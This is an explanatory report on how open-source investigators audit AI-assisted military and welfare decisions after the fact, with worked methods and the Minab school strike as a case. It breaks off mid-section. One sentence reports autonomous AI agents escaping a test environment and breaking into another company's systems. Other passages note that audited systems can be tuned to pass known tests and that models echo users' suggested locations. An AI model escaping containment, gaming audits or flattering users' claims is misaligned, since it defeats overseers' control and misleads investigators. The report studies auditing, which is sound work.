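# Open-Source Investigators as After-the-Fact Auditors of AI-Assisted Decisions

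## What do open-source investigators do, and what is there to audit?

Open-source investigation uses material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, social media posts, videos, maps and public records. Journalists, human rights researchers and volunteers took it up in the early 2010s, mostly to establish what had happened in wars whose participants denied or ignored reports of civilian deaths. Since then, armed forces and public agencies have come to rely on AI systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Many of their decisions are now AI-assisted, meaning that a person formally makes the decision after an AI system has sorted data, flagged cases or recommended an action.

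Suppose a missile destroys a building that neighbours say was a clinic, or a welfare office stops a family's payments after software rates the family as likely fraudsters. The authority may confirm that it acted but disclose nothing more. People without a security clearance or a court order can still try to find out whether the decision was wrong. Finding out whether an AI system caused the error is much harder, because outsiders usually see only the outcome.

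### The investigators and who pays them

Eliot Higgins, a British blogger, began his open-source work with the 2011 war in Libya. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Finding the faces of Afghanistan's slaughtered civilians*, he recalls noticing that online posts gave a fair picture of where the front lines were and who was fighting. He then identified weapons in videos from Syria, and in 2014 he raised just under £60,000 on Kickstarter to found Bellingcat. Its first big case was Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. According to Bellingcat's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its researchers traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Air Defense Brigade. They used social media posts, checks by many volunteers, and geolocation, which means working out where a photograph or video was taken by matching its features to maps and satellite images.

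Bellingcat has taught these methods ever since (53 workshops for about 1,090 people in 2024), and other groups now use them for different ends. Airwars, a British non-profit that began by tracking the US-led bombing of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, does casualty recording, which means documenting each death by name, place and source under fixed rules of corroboration. Its staff read local-language media every day, save what they find, write an account of each incident and locate it as exactly as the material allows. Airwars' *Casualty Recording* lists 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths across 12 conflicts. The archive collects allegations, so these totals are not court findings.

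Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have digital teams that work alongside researchers who interview witnesses. The New York Times, the BBC and other newsrooms have visual-investigation units. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, builds digital models of buildings and streets, then places videos and testimony inside them.

The groups often work together. Bellingcat partnered with 22 news organisations in 2024, and Amnesty's report on Gaza that year cited a count by Bellingcat and Scripps News of more than 150 damaged or destroyed cultural and religious sites. Collaboration helps with quality, but it also means that two organisations reporting the same finding may be relying on a single observation.

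Most of the money comes from foundations. Bellingcat's *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) show income of €10.7 million, of which €8.3 million came from other non-profit organisations. Income was €4.5 million the year before, and most of the increase came from unexpected donations to the American arm. Bellingcat's policy is to stay independent of money from individual governments, although the European Commission is among its named funders. Under its *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025), it generally does not publish the names of individual donors, for privacy and security reasons. Individuals gave about 5 per cent of its income in 2024.

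Airwars' *Funding* page lists a similar mix of foundations, academic grants and public donations. Some funders, including Wellspring Philanthropic Fund, have supported both groups. According to Bellingcat's accounts, several funders have cut back on independent media, and like-minded organisations now compete for the same pool. A few foundations could therefore weaken several supposedly separate watchdogs at once by withdrawing their support.

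### Six steps from data to action

US forces use the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, to combine intelligence data and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage with AI. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. By March 2026, every US regional command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

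The fullest public description of Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds detail on the system's use in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Together they give enough detail to set out an AI-assisted decision as a chain of six steps.

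1. **Stored data.** The authority already holds maps, databases and old target files. A stale entry here can mislead everyone further along, and it is one suspected cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.
2. **Collection.** Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications add new data. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 sources in 2024.
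3. **Sorting or detection.** Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video, and a yellow box appears around each on the analyst's screen. Large language models can also search thousands of such detections for patterns over time.
4. **Recommendation.** The software can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and propose aircraft or weapons for each according to distance, fuel and time to strike.
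5. **Human approval.** An officer accepts or rejects the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, does its damage at this point.
6. **Action.** The strike takes place, sensors record the effect, and the software can draw up a new target list from the damage reports within minutes.

A welfare office follows the same steps with more routine records. It holds a civil registry, collects application forms and bank records, runs a program that gives each household a risk score, and receives a list of households to investigate. After a caseworker signs, the household's payment stops.

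"The AI got it wrong" can refer to more than one of these steps. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and argue that criticisms of one type often do not apply to another. A detection model might mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher, while a recommendation program might correctly identify a minor depot but rank it far too high. Better image recognition would not fix the second error.

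How well human approval works depends partly on how much time people have. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have done before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. People may also have fewer steps to carry out. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company, that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect everything else, from sensor to weapon.

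Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Palantir's documents, Pentagon demonstrations and interviews with people who built the system, and this weakens any outside inquiry. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

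### Three kinds of audit

An outcome audit checks what a decision did and whether the result was wrong. A process audit checks how the authority reached the decision, including the data, the recommendation, the human review and the approval. A model audit tests the AI system itself, typically by giving it cases with known answers and counting the errors.

The three kinds of audit can reach different conclusions about the same event. Suppose that, in the clinic case, the detection model correctly picked out a walled compound, an old file listed the compound as a barracks, and the officer who signed followed every rule. An outcome audit would find a terrible mistake. A model audit would find nothing wrong with the detector, and a process audit would find the fault only if somebody checked the age of the file. Conversely, an officer who approves every recommendation unread may be lucky for months,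 and every outcome audit in that time will find no mistakes.

Academic writers on AI auditing divide the field a little differently. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed governance audits of the companies that make AI, model audits of the systems, and application audits of the products in use. *Audit Cards* (2025) keeps the distinction. The process-oriented audits in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), like governance audits, look at how an organisation governs itself. A process audit of a strike or a stopped payment is narrower, since it follows one decision through one office.

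People use the word "attribution" for two things. In a war it usually means showing who carried out an act, such as whose missile it was. In an inquiry into an AI-assisted decision it can mean showing which part of the decision process caused an error. Knowing who carried out an act helps only a little in finding what caused the error.

### What each level of access permits

Strictly speaking, open-source investigators are not auditors. By the convention described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a company conducts a first-party audit of its own product, a customer or the customer's contractor conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body engaged for the purpose conducts a third-party audit. Scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count, though the paper credits these outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of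 algorithmic harm. It also surveys audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, mainly in the United States, and finds that all of them had some way to get confidential information, whereas outside oversight of AI products generally has no such access.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual levels of access. The deployment records row in the table below follows *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers how to investigate an AI system after an incident.

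| What the investigator holds | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces only | Checking what happened, where, when and to whom | What the AI system produced in this case |
| Black-box access: sending inputs and reading outputs | Measuring errors and bias on test cases | Why the errors occur, and what staff did with the output |
| Deployment records: logs, prompts, retrieved documents | Reconstructing what the system received and produced in this case | Faults inside the model |
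| White-box access: the model's weights and internal activity | Finding hidden faults and testing parts separately | How the authority used the system |
| Outside-the-box access: code, documentation, training data, internal tests | Tracing a fault to data or to a design choice | What happened on the day, unless logs come with it |

Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean partial access to a model's inner workings, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to deployment records but not the model. Those records matter most for a process audit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a similar list of what is needed to find causes: activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used.

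Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Casper and colleagues think it is too little for a rigorous one, partly because a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured how well they did with different numbers of queries, amounts of computing capacity and levels of access to the target model's internals. More queries and computing capacity helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Internal access was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped in the answer to a different input. The researchers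 used small classifiers that they had trained themselves, so the results are only suggestive about a real benefits system. They suggest that a welfare agency could let outsiders check its risk scores for bias without handing over the model, provided it allowed enough test cases, but that checking whether the agency reported its scores honestly would require access to the model's internals.

Even formal inquiries get little access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes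 more generally that outside access to the most advanced systems is still at the developer's discretion.

Auditing gets harder as time passes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that some of the most telling evidence, such as the exact text and data a model had when it answered, exists only briefly and that operators rarely save it. A provider can also update a model without notice, and outsiders then can't repeat the original test. Maven, for example, used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the Iran campaign, and in 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Claude after a contract dispute, so a later auditor might find a different model.

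### Starting from the last step

Open-source investigators usually sit in the top row of the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's weakest investigator, a regulator with black-box access, can at least see what the system produced. Someone looking at a crater on a satellite image cannot tell whether any software recommended the strike. Outsiders' one advantage is that they see what the system's use did to people. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while external researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests never bring out.

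Investigators therefore start with the action and work backwards. They establish where it happened by geolocation and when by chronolocation, which uses clues such as shadows or weather to work out when a scene was filmed. Change detection compares satellite images of one place over time to show what was built, altered or destroyed there. Casualty recording supplies the names of casualties. Investigators must also choose a standard of proof, which is how sure they have to be before they state a finding. Standards range from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "beyond reasonable doubt".

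Investigators then put their findings to the authority. Armed forces also run their own internal inquiries, called civilian harm assessments, into whether an operation killed or injured civilians. In *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth*, published by CIPS, a Canadian centre for international policy studies, Emily Tripp of Airwars notes that Britain still says it has evidence of only one civilian death from its decade-long campaign against Islamic State. Tripp's organisation has a stake in the argument, but so low a figure for a campaign that helped level densely populated cities explains why outsiders keep separate records.

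The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's work in Afghanistan gives an idea of how far back along the chain investigators can reach. In September 2018 a bomb killed Masih ur-Rahman Mubarez's wife, seven children and four teenage relatives. The US and Afghan militaries were the only forces carrying out air strikes in the country, and both denied responsibility. After months of work with The New York Times, the Bureau used a photograph of the wreckage to show that the bomb was American, and the exact coordinates of the house led the US military to reverse its denial. Even then the military called the allegation only "possible", neither accepting nor rejecting responsibility.

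The Bureau next investigated 21 strikes from 2019, and more than 150 volunteers signed up through Bellingcat to help. They asked whether each strike had happened, whether it had killed civilians and who had carried it out, which was the hardest question. After months of searching, they had made some progress on every case, though in some they had found only a few more news reports or posts that nobody could verify. At that rate, they would have needed years to investigate a single day of the 2026 campaign in Iran. When the Bureau took its findings to the US military's press office at Bagram airfield, a spokesman called for an end to the fighting but did not answer any of the specific allegations. The forces involved kept any records of who had approved the strikes and on what information.

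## How do investigators reconstruct an event from public traces?

Outside investigators follow much the same steps for an office bombing in Yemen as for a missile strike in Iran. An early mistake leads to errors in the later steps, since an investigator who places a video on the wrong street will probably get the time and the building wrong too.

### Finding and saving material

Bellingcat's work on Yemen is a useful example because its staff recorded what went wrong as well as what worked. *Bellingcat's Yemen Project* (Waters, 2022) describes how Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network, a group of lawyers, brought together more than 40 journalists, technologists and lawyers for four days in January 2019. Their aim was to examine 100 air strikes that the Saudi-led coalition had allegedly carried out. They searched social media, local news sites and blogs, and noted their search terms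 so that others could check whether they had looked for evidence on both sides.

According to Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026), a researcher starts with a single allegation that has a date and a place, searches for every other source that refers to it, and files them all under one event code.

Posts disappear, so investigators save them at once. The Yemen team sent each link to the Yemeni Archive, which stored a copy and computed its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A browser tool called Hunchly logged every page the investigator visited. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the archive saved it, but the original may already have been old or mislabelled. Neither tool worked on some websites, and some participants forgot to turn the software on.

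The larger weakness is that investigators can find only what somebody filmed and managed to post. During Iran's internet blackout in 2026, videos only trickled out. In the Yemen case, the team also lacked local knowledge because the Yemeni journalists who were supposed to join by video link could not connect.

### Geolocation

On 7 May 2018 the coalition bombed a building in Sana'a, and several news outlets reported a strike on the Presidential Palace. Waters explains how Bellingcat found the right address. Satellite images showed no new damage at the palace, and no resident had posted about bombs there, although several had shared photographs of an explosion elsewhere in the city. The investigators found buildings from one of those photographs on a satellite image and used their alignment to draw a line on the map from the camera through the explosion. They then matched features in other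 pictures to find the exact spot. Wikimapia, a map that volunteers label, had listed the building there as a presidential office since before the war.

If the investigator's line is off by one degree, it misses by about 17 metres at a distance of one kilometre, which can be enough to identify the wrong house in a dense city. Still, the method is sometimes more accurate than a visit. Waters reports several strikes for which footage corrected a slightly wrong place or time recorded by teams on the ground.

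Geolocation fails most often because an image has too little distinctive detail. *The use of explosive weapons in videos and images*, a study that drew on footage from Gaza, scored each clip from one to five by how distinctive its features were, with blurry or generic clips scoring one. A clip of smoke over a row of similar concrete roofs could show any of dozens of streets, and heavy bombing removes the landmarks that would tell them apart. Airwars therefore states how precise each location is, from "exact", which requires visual proof, down to a neighbourhood or district.

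### Chronolocation

An event can have happened no later than the earliest post showing it. Investigators use shadows to narrow the time further. In a still from Sana'a, Waters treated a standing man as one unit tall and measured his shadow at 0.43 units. That puts the sun about 67 degrees above the horizon, and the online tool SunCalc converts that angle into a time of day.

This worked well because the sun passes almost overhead in Sana'a in May, and its height was changing by about 14 degrees an hour at that point. Minab in late February is a harder case. Suppose someone filmed a clip there (27.11° N, 57.08° E) on 28 February 2026, between 10:45 and 11:30. The calculation uses the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead, −7.9° on that date) and the hour angle H, which is 15 degrees for each hour before or after solar noon.

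Clock time first has to become solar time. Minab lies 4.58 degrees east of the meridian on which Iranian time is based, which puts its sun 18.3 minutes ahead of the clock. In late February the sun also runs about 12.6 minutes behind an even clock, so solar time in Minab is 5.7 minutes ahead of clock time. At 10:45 there are 69 minutes to go until solar noon, and H is −17.3°. Two standard formulas give the sun's height h and its angle A from due south:

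sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

sin A = cos δ · sin H ÷ cos h

At 10:45 the sun is 51 degrees above the horizon at a compass direction of 152°, and the shadow points the opposite way.

| Local time | Sun's direction | Sun's height | Direction of shadow | Shadow of a person 1.70 m tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | 152.0° | 51.2° | 332° | 1.37 m |
| 11:00 | 157.5° | 52.6° | 338° | 1.30 m |
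| 11:15 | 163.4° | 53.7° | 343° | 1.25 m |
| 11:30 | 169.6° | 54.5° | 350° | 1.21 m |

Near noon, a shadow's direction is a better guide to the time than its length. Over these 45 minutes the shadow turns by almost 18 degrees but shortens by only 16 centimetres. An investigator who misjudges the direction by two degrees gets the time wrong by about five minutes. A five-centimetre error in the length, which a sloping street or a stooping pedestrian can easily cause, shifts the estimate by about 14 minutes. An investigator also cannot tell morning from afternoon by length, since the shadow is as long at 13:03 as at 10:45.

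To measure direction, the investigator needs something in the picture with a known bearing, such as a road or a wall also visible on a satellite image, so they have to geolocate the clip first. The date also has to come from another source, because the sun follows the same path over Minab around 13 October, about 26 minutes earlier by the clock. A clip from the previous autumn could therefore pass the shadow test with a plausible time.

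### Comparing optical satellite images

To detect change, an investigator compares the last clear satellite image from before an event with the first clear one after it. Any change between the images happened between those two dates. Smaller pixels show more detail, and more frequent satellite passes narrow the period in which the damage could have occurred.

| Type of image | Ground covered by one pixel | New image | Cost |
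|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | Every five days | Free |
| Sentinel-1, radar | 10 m | Every 12 days from the same orbit; once or twice a week over Iran from all orbits | Free |
| Commercial, medium resolution | About 3 m | About daily | Paid |
| Commercial, high resolution | About 30 to 50 cm | On order, often within a day or so | Paid |

An analyst may just be able to make out a one-metre hole on a 50-centimetre image, where it covers about two pixels each way. The hole is invisible on a Sentinel-2 image, which shows only large marks, such as the blackened patch on a warehouse roof at Al Udeid air base in Qatar after an Iranian missile attack. Matarova and Suleimenova, in *Satellite-based Conflict Damage Detection*, chose Sentinel-2 to train a damage detector for Ukraine because sharper images cost too much. One high-resolution pass over the whole country would cost more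 than $13 million.

Cloud is the most common obstacle, covering many parts of Ukraine for more than 60 per cent of the year. A camera looking straight down also misses a wall blown in from the side. Even perfect before-and-after images don't establish the cause, because a demolished house and a bombed house can both end up as bare ground.

Errors in the map that investigators lay over images can also mislead them. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, found that public maps still showed demolished buildings, a shopping centre near Chernihiv was missing, and software had outlined boats and aircraft as buildings.

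### Detecting damage by radar

Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a free radar map of damage in Iran and the Gulf in 2026, when commercial companies were restricting their images. The map uses a method that Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London, had already applied to Gaza and Ukraine. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, relies on a textbook statistical test, which the software repeats for every pixel:

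1. Collect a year of echoes from before the war and work out their average and their usual spread.
2. Do the same for a period after the war began, one month in Bellingcat's examples.
3. Divide the difference between the two averages by the amount of variation one would expect from noise alone.
4. Flag the pixel if the result, called t, exceeds a chosen cut-off.

The formula is t = |m₂ − m₁| ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where m is the average echo, s its spread and n the number of images, with 1 for before and 2 for after. If a warehouse roof's echo usually varies by one decibel (the unit of echo strength) and drops by three, then with 30 images from before the war and three from after, t is about 5, which is a strong signal. If the echo from a busy lorry park usually varies by four decibels and drops by the same three, t from the same number of images is only about 1.2. Ballinger's recommended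 cut-off for Ukraine was 1.63, so the software would flag the roof but not the lorry park.

Comparing each pixel with its own past avoids a problem with trained AI detectors, which can perform much worse in cities they weren't trained on. Ballinger cites an earlier system that had an AUC of 0.87 in Raqqa after training there, but 0.58 after training only on Aleppo. The t-test, with no training, had an AUC of 0.77 in Raqqa. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

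Estimates of how well the t-test works vary a good deal. Ballinger later published results by city on the software's public download page on PyPI, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*. Dietrich and colleagues reran the test in Ukraine, as did Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026) in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged buildings that were damaged, and recall is the share of damaged buildings that the test flagged.

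| Source | Test area | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballinger, 2024 | 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq | 0.78 | 40% | 73% |
| PyPI page | 873,072 buildings in the same four places | 0.84 | 48% | 74% |
| Bellingcat, on the journal version | 30 cities, with Sudan added | 0.87 | Not given | Not given |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Ukraine | 0.76 | 62% | 76% |
| Ślesiński and colleagues | Seven Ukrainian cities | 0.66 | Not given | Not given |

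The two independent teams got lower AUC values than Ballinger did, partly because of choices they made. Ballinger counts every building without a damage label as intact, while Dietrich and colleagues used a stricter definition. Ślesiński and colleagues say that their version of the software was probably too cautious. All five rows also share a weakness, because their damage labels come from United Nations analysts who marked damage by eye on sharper satellite images, and nobody checked those labels building by building on the ground.

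For a scattered air campaign, precision (the share of flagged buildings that are actually damaged) matters more than AUC. If bombs damaged 20 of a town's 10,000 buildings, software that caught 15 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the intact buildings would list 514 buildings, 97 per cent of them false alarms. In the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk, where 0.11 per cent of the buildings had damage, the t-test reached one of its best AUCs, 0.93, but its precision was under 3 per cent. In Gaza, where more than half of the buildings had damage, precision was 70 per cent. Much of Iran probably looks more like Kremenchuk, so a coloured square on the map there gives an investigator a place to check. Bellingcat presents the map this way and advises users to confirm each spot with photographs or optical images.

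A pixel about ten metres wide cannot show a small hole in a roof. Its echo combines signals from about 100 square metres, which can include things such as roof, walls, yard and parked cars. A one-metre missile hole changes less than 1 per cent of that area, too little to distinguish from the pixel's ordinary variation, even if the rooms below are wrecked. In Ballinger's sample, 26 per cent of buildings were smaller than a single pixel. Bellingcat notes that drone damage to the side of a tower block does not readily appear either.

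The radar map also can't reliably distinguish damage to one building from damage to its neighbours. Half of Ballinger's false alarms lay within 31 metres of a building that was actually damaged, because rubble, fire and coarse pixels spread the signal. Where a school stands next to a military base, as in Minab, a damage signal covering both doesn't show which one the missiles hit.

Dietrich and colleagues show that destruction can strengthen the radar echo, weaken it or leave it almost unchanged, and that the same event can look different from another orbit. Their trained model beat the t-test on the same data, with 67 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall. When they raised its threshold to reach 90 per cent precision, it found only 47 per cent of the damage. Its estimates of damage away from the front line were also far higher than the World Bank's figures suggest, apparently because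 it classified construction as bomb damage.

A second family of radar methods measures coherence, which is how closely two radar images of the same place match. LMU Munich's *Using public satellite imagery* describes a version that estimates how much each pixel's coherence normally varies, then how unlikely a sudden drop would be by chance. Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) uses coherence to map building damage in Iran and Lebanon from 28 February 2026 to their ceasefires. If its map and Bellingcat's agree on a building, that is some reassurance, but both use Sentinel-1 and can miss the same damage.

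Because the data and code are free, people without specialist training can make such maps. A political scientist did so for the strikes on Iran in a commentary for NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, but cautioned that deciding where to look takes regional knowledge and that the images mean little without political and military context.

### Identifying the weapon

Investigators examine a weapon fragment for part numbers, makers' codes, bolt patterns and the shape of fins or engine parts, then compare these with photographs of known weapons. If they have a video, they compare the clearest frames of the weapon with reference footage. An article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) shows a still from Minab next to an image of a Tomahawk cruise missile filmed over Tehran earlier in the conflict.

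Identifying a weapon is only part of attribution, which means showing who carried out an attack. In the Afghan case described earlier, proof that the bomb was American was strong evidence of who dropped it, because only US and Afghan forces were flying strikes. In Yemen, the coalition used weapons from several suppliers, so investigators would have learned more from a British part about arms sales than about which air force dropped the bomb.

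Fragments can also mislead. People move or sell them, and a street attacked several times may hold fragments from every attack. Cruise missiles with similar bodies and wings are hard to tell apart in blurred footage. Experts looking at the same crater sometimes disagree, and Airwars has a grade for incidents in which they do.

### Recording the dead

Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) describes how the organisation records casualties in Gaza. An incident is one time and place where sources allege that an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Arabic-speaking researchers collect every source they can find, whatever its politics. Airwars then gives each incident two grades, one for who carried out the strike and one for the civilian harm.

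| Question | Grade | Airwars' rule for Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Declared | One side has accepted responsibility for the strike |
| | Likely | At least two sources explicitly name the same side |
| | Single source claim | Only one source explicitly names a side |
| | Contested | Sources name different sides, or none names any |
| Were civilians harmed? | Confirmed | One side has accepted that it killed or injured civilians |
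| | Fair | Two or more credible reports, at least one of which names a side |
| | Weak | Too little corroboration so far |
| | Contested | Competing claims about which side caused the harm |
| | Discounted | Later information suggests that the first reports were wrong |

Airwars's grades measure how far sources agree, not the probability that a claim is true. Sources that agree may not be independent, as when two neighbourhood pages repeat one man's post. Airwars relaxed the "fair" rule for Gaza because people there rarely name the Israeli military, whose responsibility they take for granted. A case is "confirmed" only if the attacker admits it, so a military that admits nothing will have no confirmed cases, however strong the evidence.

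For each incident, Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum number of deaths. It uses the latest figure from each source, so if a hospital first reports five dead and later ten, only the ten counts. Missing people are excluded until a source states that they have died. Airwars treats the dead as civilians unless a source indicates otherwise. If sources disagree about whether the dead were civilians or fighters, the minimum for both groups drops to zero. For example, if a strike kills four men whom one source calls farmers and another calls militants, Airwars records 0 to 4 civilians and 0 to 4 militants. Adding up the minimums therefore leaves out all four men, although nobody disputes that they died.

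Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, records a range from the lowest to the highest number of deaths that at least two independent sources published. If five sources report 7, 7, 10, 10 and 25 deaths, Iraq Body Count would record 7 to 10, while Airwars' method would give 7 to 25. Iraq Body Count's rule protects against a single exaggerated report. Airwars' method keeps a lone high count, which may be the most accurate if that source reached the hospital last. Recorders also differ in how they decide who was a civilian. Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* describes some that follow the majority of sources and others that trust certain kinds of source more. Totals from two organisations are comparable only if their rules match.

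Reconstructing an event takes time. Airwars separates "researched" incidents, for which it has gathered the sources, from "assessed" ones, which have passed at least three rounds of review. The Yemen Project planned 100 full reports and published 21 before money and staff time ran out.

### Investigators' own use of AI

That workload explains the appeal of AI tools. Bellingcat tested early chatbots at geolocation in 2023, and in June 2025 it ran 500 tests using its staff's holiday photographs of cities and remote countryside. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a rerun two months later, which used 20 photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did markedly worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. For a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, most older models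 answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two GPT-5 versions answered France, and only AI Mode named the right town. Most of the 24 models invented something at some point.

Those models are now old, and tests from 2026 use many more images and stricter measures. In *GeoAgent (2026)*, models could move around a scene before answering, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometres and named the right city 50.1 per cent of the time. The human figures were 996 kilometres and 7.1 per cent. In *GeoContext (2026)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed 52.6 per cent of photographs within one kilometre and Gemini Flash 51.2 per cent. Such a model can quickly narrow a search from a continent to a district, but an investigator must still find the building, and a city has thousands of buildings within a one-kilometre radius.

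Even these figures may overstate how well the models would locate a new clip from a war zone, because they may do well on the tests by recognising familiar photographers or photographs. *Where or Who? (2026)* covers newer systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which its researchers queried in October and November 2026. It shows that rankings change once a test accounts for photographer leakage, in which pictures by the same person appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers also worried that the models had seen some of the public test photographs, with their coordinates, during training.

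Investigators usually start with a claim, such as a caption that names a town, and an AI model may simply repeat it. *GeoContext* measured how often models echoed a location hint from the user, and found rates of 12.2 per cent for Gemini Flash, 19.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 42.3 per cent for a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Models also confirmed false claims about where a picture came from. An investigator who asks "Is this Minab?" may therefore get a yes that only repeats the suggestion, and does better to withhold the caption and ask where the picture might be. Otherwise investigators may show the same automation bias they suspect in the officers whose decisions they examine.

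Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a 2025 experiment by Columbia University's Tow Center in which chatbots were even worse at identifying dates than places. A model that got the place wrong often got the date wrong as well.

Evidence on AI for the rest of the work is thin. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies, of which more than 20 raised concerns about invented output. Only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system, and it found a rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Results also depend on the test format. In one study of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 72 per cent for human experts, but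 when other researchers had models follow a real analyst's workflow, none wrote reports that analysts would accept. Most of the work in the review concerns collecting and analysing material, and much less concerns verification.

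## What did outsiders establish about the Minab school strike?

Minab is a city in south-eastern Iran, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school there and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Foreign journalists and rights groups could not reach the site, so they worked from satellite images, lists of names, phone calls and videos, many of them from Iranian state media. Most public information about why the school was a target comes from American officials who spoke anonymously.

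More than 30 Iranian schools share the school's name and serve families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. The Minab school stood beside a Guard navy base. Some pupils were officers' children, and others came from the mostly Baluch town and nearby villages. Boys used the ground floor and girls the upper one, though early reports called it a "girls' school".

### The morning of 28 February

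Most of the timeline comes from Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), published in March, and the Associated Press's July article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Witness accounts come from Airwars (2026), whose record of the strike draws on dozens of sources, and from the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, for which reporters interviewed a bereaved father by phone.

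| Local time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 to 9:45 | The first bombs fall on Iran | Associated Press, Amnesty International |
| About 10:00 | School staff start phoning parents | Amnesty International, through a Minab resident |
| 10:15 | State media announce that all schools are closing | Associated Press |
| 10:23 | A satellite image shows the school and base undamaged | Amnesty International |
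| 10:45 | The strike, according to the provincial governor | Amnesty International |
| 11:00 to 11:10 | Two families get calls to collect their children | Airwars, Washington Post |
| 11:16 to 11:20 | The strike, according to a surviving teacher, a father and an Iranian news site | Airwars, Washington Post |
| 11:49 | A video of smoke over the base appears online | Amnesty International |

The governor's time of 10:45 is probably too early, because nobody would have asked parents at 11:00 or 11:10 to collect children from a building that missiles had already destroyed. The father, Abdollah Karyanipak, contradicted the official time even though he spoke in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties. An investigator could determine the time of the strike from a clip of the impact that shows one clear shadow.

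The later time also means the school had longer to evacuate, more than an hour after the first calls. Many pupils lived in villages some distance away, and staff stayed with those whose parents had not yet arrived. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264. If that is right, the missiles killed between just under half and about seven in ten of them.

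### Did Iran hit its own school?
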